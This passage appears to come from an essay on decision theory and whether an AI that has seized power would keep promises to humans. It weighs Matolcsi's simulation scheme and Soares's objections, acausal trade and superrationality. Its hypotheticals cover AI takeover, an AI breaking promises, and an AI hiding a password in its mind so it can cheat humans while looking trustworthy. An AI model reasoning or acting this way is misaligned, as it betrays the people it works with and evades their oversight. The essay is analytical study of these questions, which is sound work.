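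There is also some evidence about training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn more reward. DiGiovanni cites an argument by Garrabrant about a learner playing a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it. The same could happen in the promise game. Suppose the learner usually pays, so the promisee expects payment and trusts it. Occasionally it tries breaking its promise at random. She can't foresee these random breaches, so each one earns it 10 instead of 6, and it learns to break its promise more often. Eventually she notices and stops trusting it, but by then it treats her distrust as unrelated to its choices.

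DiGiovanni also cites a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, one family of reinforcement learning methods can settle only on policies that still look best once the agent expects to follow them. In Newcomb's problem, this means taking both boxes. Results like these count against the idea that training will produce functional decision theorists by default. They don't rule it out for systems that also learn from human writing, since those systems can learn about the arguments for taking one box and may come to act on them.

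Schwarz thinks evolution may have solved a similar problem in another way, by shaping what people care about. If a blackmail victim is so proud that he would rather be ruined than give in, refusing is his best act even under causal decision theory. If someone cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own, she will stay silent in the prisoner's dilemma. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would therefore give a causal decision theorist some concern for others. Training an AI to value keeping its word would be the same kind of solution.

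Once a single agent has won, competition can no longer select among ways of reasoning. If that agent already reasoned updatelessly when it took power, it might keep doing so indefinitely, because no rival could profit from the debts it went on paying. If it was a causal reasoner when it took power, no later predictor would give it a reason to change.

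## Is there still an audience? Simulators, aliens and distant agents

A singleton may rule everything within its reach without knowing what lies beyond it. It could be inside a computer simulation whose operators are watching, it could meet aliens in a billion years, or agents too far away ever to contact could be reasoning about the same choice. If a simulator watches a victorious AI keep its promise to humans and then rewards it, she gives it a reputational reason to treat them well. People who write about AI often group this possibility with the others as "acausal" reasons, meaning reasons that don't depend on what the AI's act would bring about, even though the simulator's reward would be a result of the act.

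### Ten planets for sparing one

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes creating such observers. Suppose a civilization like ours builds a superintelligence that shares its aims, then settles much of the universe. Matolcsi wants that civilization to simulate many societies on the verge of building powerful AI, in enough detail that a young AI that had just seized power couldn't tell the simulation from reality. When an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch how it treats the humans. If it leaves them alive and free, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms them, it gets at most a server to run on.

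The AI has to choose without knowing whether its world is real. Suppose it wants as many planets as possible and puts the chance that it is in one of these simulations at *s*. If it spares humans, it loses one planet in the real world but gains ten in a simulation. It should therefore spare them when 10*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, that is, when *s* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

| Chance of being in such a simulation | Expected gain from sparing humans, in planets |
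|---|---|
| 1% | −0.89 |
| 5% | −0.45 |
| 9.1% | 0 |
| 50% | 4.5 |
| 90% | 8.9 |

An AI following causal decision theory would make the same calculation, because in a simulation its act causes the payment. Oesterheld (2017) makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. A causal decision theorist who cares how much money the real agent gets may take only the opaque box if he might be a simulation that the predictor is using to decide how to fill it. He is still following causal decision theory, but is unsure whether he is in the simulation.

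Matolcsi's simulators reward AIs for sparing humans, not for keeping promises. An AI that had promised humans half the universe and left them only Earth would still get its ten planets. Simulators could reward kept promises instead, but the reward would have to be in proportion to what the AI had promised. Soares treats one star system as about 1 part in 2⁷⁵ of the resources within reach, so half of those resources is about 2 × 10²² star systems. Even for a reward of ten star systems, the AI would hand over half the universe only if it put the chance that its world was real below about 5 in 10²².

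The relevant act also has to happen early enough for the simulators to see it. Matolcsi requires the AI to rewrite itself so that it will never harm the humans on Earth, before it becomes capable enough to find out whether its world is real. As it spreads through the galaxy, it will grow more confident that nobody would bother to simulate so much, but by then it can no longer turn on the humans. A promise to hand over distant galaxies would fall due much later. The simulators could reward the AI for binding itself to keep that promise, but they would probably never see it hand over the galaxies.

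In another version of the proposal, the successful civilization works out what an AI in the AI's position would do, without watching it. If that AI would spare humans, the civilization spends some of its own resources on what the AI wants. Matolcsi regards this as essentially the same deal, but it gives the AI a different reason to spare humans. Because the civilization is now predicting the AI, an AI that is certain its world is real could still have a policy-level reason to spare them, while an equally certain causal AI would have none. The prediction could also be very sensitive to the AI's policy, because a mature superintelligence would be studying a young one, whereas humans trying to read the AI before its release would be studying something more capable than themselves.

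### What the simulators could afford

Soares had earlier argued that an AI would know when it had reached the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation humans can run, and a real stock market's response to a superintelligence's trades would be hard to fake. Matolcsi answers that this rules out simulations by people today but not by a civilization with the resources of whole galaxies. An AI could run tests before sparing anyone, but it would forfeit ten planets if its world turned out to be a simulation. The threshold of 1/11 therefore also applies to the decision to test.

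Soares also asks why simulators would reward an AI for kindness to humans rather than for filling the universe with corkscrews. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 20% chance that its simulators would give it ten planets for sparing humans, a 15% chance that they would give it ten for destroying them, and a 65% chance that its world is real, in which case sparing humans loses it one planet. The expected value of sparing them is then 2 − 1.5 − 0.65 = −0.15 planets, so the AI destroys them.

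Matolcsi replies that humanity's descendants have a special reason to simulate Earth, and that some would give up much more than a planet to save it. An AI that valued all planets equally wouldn't outbid them. He published the essay partly so that a future AI could learn from it that some humans would want to carry out the plan. This makes friendly simulators more likely than simulators who care about corkscrews, but the AI can't infer from it how many other groups might be making offers.

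In comments on Matolcsi's essay, Soares objected that the number of simulations makes no difference. Suppose that out of every ten civilizations like ours, one succeeds and nine lose control to an AI. If all nine AIs spare their humans, they give up nine planets in total. An AI that cares about the total number of planets devoted to its goals, wherever they are, gains from this policy if the successful civilization gives more than nine in return. That civilization could give ten planets to one simulated AI or a hundred-thousandth of a planet to each of a million, and the total would be the same. With a million simulations, each AI is almost certain to be in one but would gain almost nothing there.

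Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that maximizes its total resources. He still wants many simulations in case the first AI to take over is less consistent or cares mainly about its own survival. An AI that only wanted to survive would care a great deal about being one of a million copies whose survival depended on how they treated humans. For such AIs he suggests a better bargain:

- An AI that hands power to a successor that shares humanity's aims is certain to survive.
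- An AI that spares humans but keeps power has a 50% chance.
- An AI that harms them unnecessarily has at most a 25% chance.

Soares calls this a threat, and he thinks a sensible AI would ignore threats to avoid inviting more. Matolcsi replies that even an AI that refuses gets something from being created. That makes the offer less like a threat, but anyone else with enough computing power could make similar offers to the same AI. After commenters pointed this out, he agreed that the better bargain would probably fail.

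The offer to an AI that wants resources depends more on what successful civilizations can afford. Sparing humans may cost such an AI more than one planet, because it could expand sooner if it turned the whole Earth into a factory. Matolcsi estimates that this would delay it by a year at most and lose it no more than a hundred-millionth of the resources within reach. If only a share *w* of civilizations succeed, each would have to pay at least (1 − *w*)/*w* times what each losing civilization needs:

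| Share of civilizations that succeed | Payment needed to spare humans | Payment needed for half the universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.000009% of a successful civilization's resources | 4.5 times its resources |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | about 500 times |
| 1 in a million | 1% | about 500,000 times |
| 1 in a billion | 10 times its resources | about 500 million times |

Civilizations could not keep a promise of half the universe in any row of the table. Even if a third of them succeeded, each successful one would have to give up everything it had. Matolcsi accepts this and asks the AI only to leave humans alone on Earth. Soares adds that kind agents elsewhere could do more good with the same resources in universes where they don't have to trade with a hostile AI.

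Whether humans would have enough wealth to save Earth depends on *w*, which nobody knows. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly branches, and Soares warned that an estimated 20% chance of success doesn't mean that 20% of the branches end well. The outcome might already be nearly settled, so that success would be like winning 75 coin tosses in a row. The survivors would then be so rare that all their wealth would come to less than one star for each civilization that failed.

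Matolcsi and another commenter replied that chance has more influence than this. A small random event 35 years ago could have changed who was born, and therefore who worked on AI safety. Soares agreed that 75 lucky tosses would very likely be enough if they began 50 years ago. But he pointed out that survivors whose history diverged from ours that long ago would have many other doomed civilizations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

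The survivors may not want to keep the promise either. Matolcsi worries that once he and his friends are safe, he will no longer think it worth giving up ten planets for people in another history, so he wants to commit himself now. A commenter compares this to a child vowing to spend all his future money on comic books and action figures, a vow he would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi answers that an adult would probably honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his money that way.

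The survivors have the same last-period problem as the singleton. The danger has passed, the AI can't punish them, and their only reasons to reward it are their earlier promise and their concern for others. The AI has to forecast whether they will, but another commenter on the essay notes that sparing humans burdens an AI mostly during the takeover and just after it, when it may still be poor at predicting what distant civilizations will do.

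### Aliens who learn what the AI did

While negotiating a bet with Matolcsi, Soares withdrew some of his objections. He had argued that simulators couldn't concentrate their payments on AIs that really exist. Matolcsi pointed out that they could wait until a real alien species nearby was about to lose control of an AI, and use that case. Soares accepted this but thought it made the simulation unnecessary. The observers could introduce themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and give them another to live on, instead of hiding and later paying the AI two stars for giving one to its makers.

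An AI might therefore keep humans alive, or at least keep scans of their brains, because it hoped to sell them. It would have this reason even if it had promised humans nothing. But it would sell to whoever paid most, and Soares warns that the buyers might not be kind.

Some commenters hope civilizations would insure one another instead. Suppose three civilizations each have an independent 50% chance of losing control of their AI, and all agree in advance that any that keep control will pay the other AIs to spare their makers. All three species live unless all three lose control, so each has a 7/8 chance of survival. Soares doubts that the more competent civilizations would join. He compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who asks healthy non-smokers to share his medical bills. They might help him out of kindness, but he would be a bad risk for an insurance pool.

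The payments in these schemes depend on whether humans are alive, not on whether the AI kept its word. Aliens who might want to make their own deals with the AI would have more reason to care whether it keeps its promises. They might refuse to trade with it if they learned that it had betrayed its makers, and that risk would give it a reputational reason to keep its promise. However powerful it is on Earth, an AI isn't quite a singleton if aliens can refuse it something it wants.

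But the record might not worry them much, since it would show only that the AI had cheated partners who couldn't predict what it would do. Aliens who can read its reasoning don't need to rely on the record, and aliens as weak as humans may be unable to refuse it anything. The record matters most to those in between, who can defend what they own but can't read the AI's reasoning. The AI would also control most of the evidence about what happened on Earth.

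Aliens who can read the AI's mind are predictors, so it has a policy-level reason to keep its promises to them. Soares argues that this needn't help humans, because the AI could cheat them and remain just as reliable towards aliens. Suppose the AI hides a password in its mind and cooperates only with those who understand that mind well enough to find it. A superintelligent alien finds the password and sees that the AI will deal honestly with anyone who can. Humans see a complicated mind that seems mostly trustworthy, release the AI, and get nothing in return.

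Aliens could prevent this by refusing to deal with any AI that had betrayed weaker partners, just as nine discerning promisees could protect a tenth who trusts everybody. Soares doubts that many would. He sees no particular virtue in cooperating with someone who trusts everybody, and thinks such partners should protect themselves by becoming more discerning. Some aliens might refuse for the practical reason that they could barely understand the AI and the hidden password made its mind too complicated to read. He isn't sure how much complexity an AI could add before they refused. But if many species release AIs without being able to read them, an AI could gain a lot from being able to cheat those species.

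Even if some aliens did refuse to trade with an AI that had betrayed humans, this would give the AI a reason to keep its promise only if the lost trade were worth more than what it had promised. Suppose trade with aliens would eventually be worth 10% of the reachable universe to the AI, and a fifth of that trade depended on its having kept its word to humans. By betraying them it would lose 2%, so it would have a reason to keep a promise of 1% of the reachable universe but not a promise of half. Soares thinks it unlikely that all the aliens the AI might meet could together offer trade worth half the reachable universe. He gives no calculation, but the claim is plausible because the AI would have to give something in return for whatever it received. The argument is much weaker for a promise of a single star system, which a small amount of lost trade would outweigh.

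### Distant agents who reason alike

Oesterheld discusses a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people each receive a letter and reply with either C or D, without talking to one another. A player who sends C gives $2 to each of the other 19, and a player who sends D gives herself $5. Each player is $5 better off sending D, whatever the others do. But each gets $38 if everyone sends C and only $5 if everyone sends D.

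The letter also tells the players that they all think in much the same way about problems like this. Hofstadter argued that each should then send C, because the reasoning that leads one player to C will lead the others there too. He called this superrationality. The players needn't be exactly alike. If a player's decision to send C makes each of the others *x* more likely to send it, she can expect to gain $38*x* from them, which is more than the $5 she gives up if *x* is above about 13 percentage points.

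Oesterheld argues that a large enough universe probably contains many agents who reason as we do but want different things. One might care only about reducing suffering and live in a world with little suffering left, while another might care only about art and live in a world full of both art and misery. Each could do a lot for the other's goals while giving up little progress on its own. They will never meet, but if they reason alike, each can take its own decision to help as evidence that the other will help too.

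Unlike simulators and aliens, these distant agents never watch the AI, read its mind or learn what it did. The AI's only reason to cooperate is the logical correlation between its decision and theirs, so it gains nothing by pretending to cooperate. Oesterheld notes that an agent that looks for ways to seem generous has evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same. An AI that uses causal decision theory would have no reason to take part, since nothing it does can affect the distant agents.

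Distance also makes later evidence less likely to weaken the correlation. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a player is about to post her C when a postal worker, whose predictions are almost always right, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will send D. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so unless she reasons updatelessly, she sends D too. A singleton might also find records showing that the humans who released it were only guessing. It can't find such records about agents in places it will never reach, although it might become good enough at predicting them to face the same problem.

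It is much less clear that superrationality favours keeping a promise to humans. If the AI keeps its promise, it has evidence that similar AIs elsewhere will keep promises to their own makers. This benefits those makers, but it helps the AI only if someone elsewhere owes something to agents who share its goals.

The size of the promise matters too. Oesterheld shows that when two agents can each help the other, cooperating is worthwhile if the other's gain exceeds one's own loss divided by P(C | C) − P(C | D). That difference is how much more likely the other agent is to cooperate if one cooperates than if one defects. If each agent has an 80% chance of doing whatever the other does, the difference is 0.6, so the gain must be more than 5/3 of the loss. If humans and the AI both value resources in proportion to their quantity, humans gain only as much from half the universe as the AI loses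 by giving it up, and the promise fails the test. Sparing Earth passes easily if the AI loses little and humans gain a great deal, but it would pass even if the AI had promised nothing. Oesterheld acknowledges that it is difficult to compare how much different agents value things.

The AI might also leave humans out of its cooperation. Oesterheld thinks superrational agents can safely exclude anyone who doesn't cooperate for superrational reasons. He imagines 20 sadists playing Hofstadter's game, with hours to torture a slave as the prize. If they reason alike, they should all cooperate, and each wins more hours. The slaves aren't players, so the sadists' cooperation only makes things worse for them.

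Humans might be in the slaves' position. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, only about 20% favoured taking one box in Newcomb's problem, while about 30% favoured taking both. Some humans do reason as superrationality requires, so an AI might count them as partners, but their decisions may correlate only weakly with its own.

Oesterheld warns against excluding agents just because they are too weak to return a favour. He imagines the leader of an advanced civilization who discovers a primitive one and could easily destroy it for its resources. Civilizations mostly hide, so she doesn't know whether a stronger one will someday discover hers. If the leaders of stronger civilizations reason as she does, sparing the weaker one gives her evidence that they would spare hers.

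This reasoning depends on not knowing who is strongest. In a related game, the players are on a long list, and each can either take $5 or give $2 each to at least three people further down. If nobody knows their position, similar reasoners should all give, since most of them will receive about $6 on average. But if the first player learns that he is first, he knows that nobody can give him anything, so he takes the $5. The second player can then see that the only person who could have given her money was in a different position from hers and took the $5. Cooperation can then fail one player after another down the list, as it did in Selten's chain of towns.

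A singleton knows it is above humans on the list, but it may not know whether anyone is above it. While unsure, it may have a reason to be generous to those below it. If it became certain that it was first, Oesterheld's argument would give it a reason to stay generous only if it had already bound itself or reasoned updatelessly.
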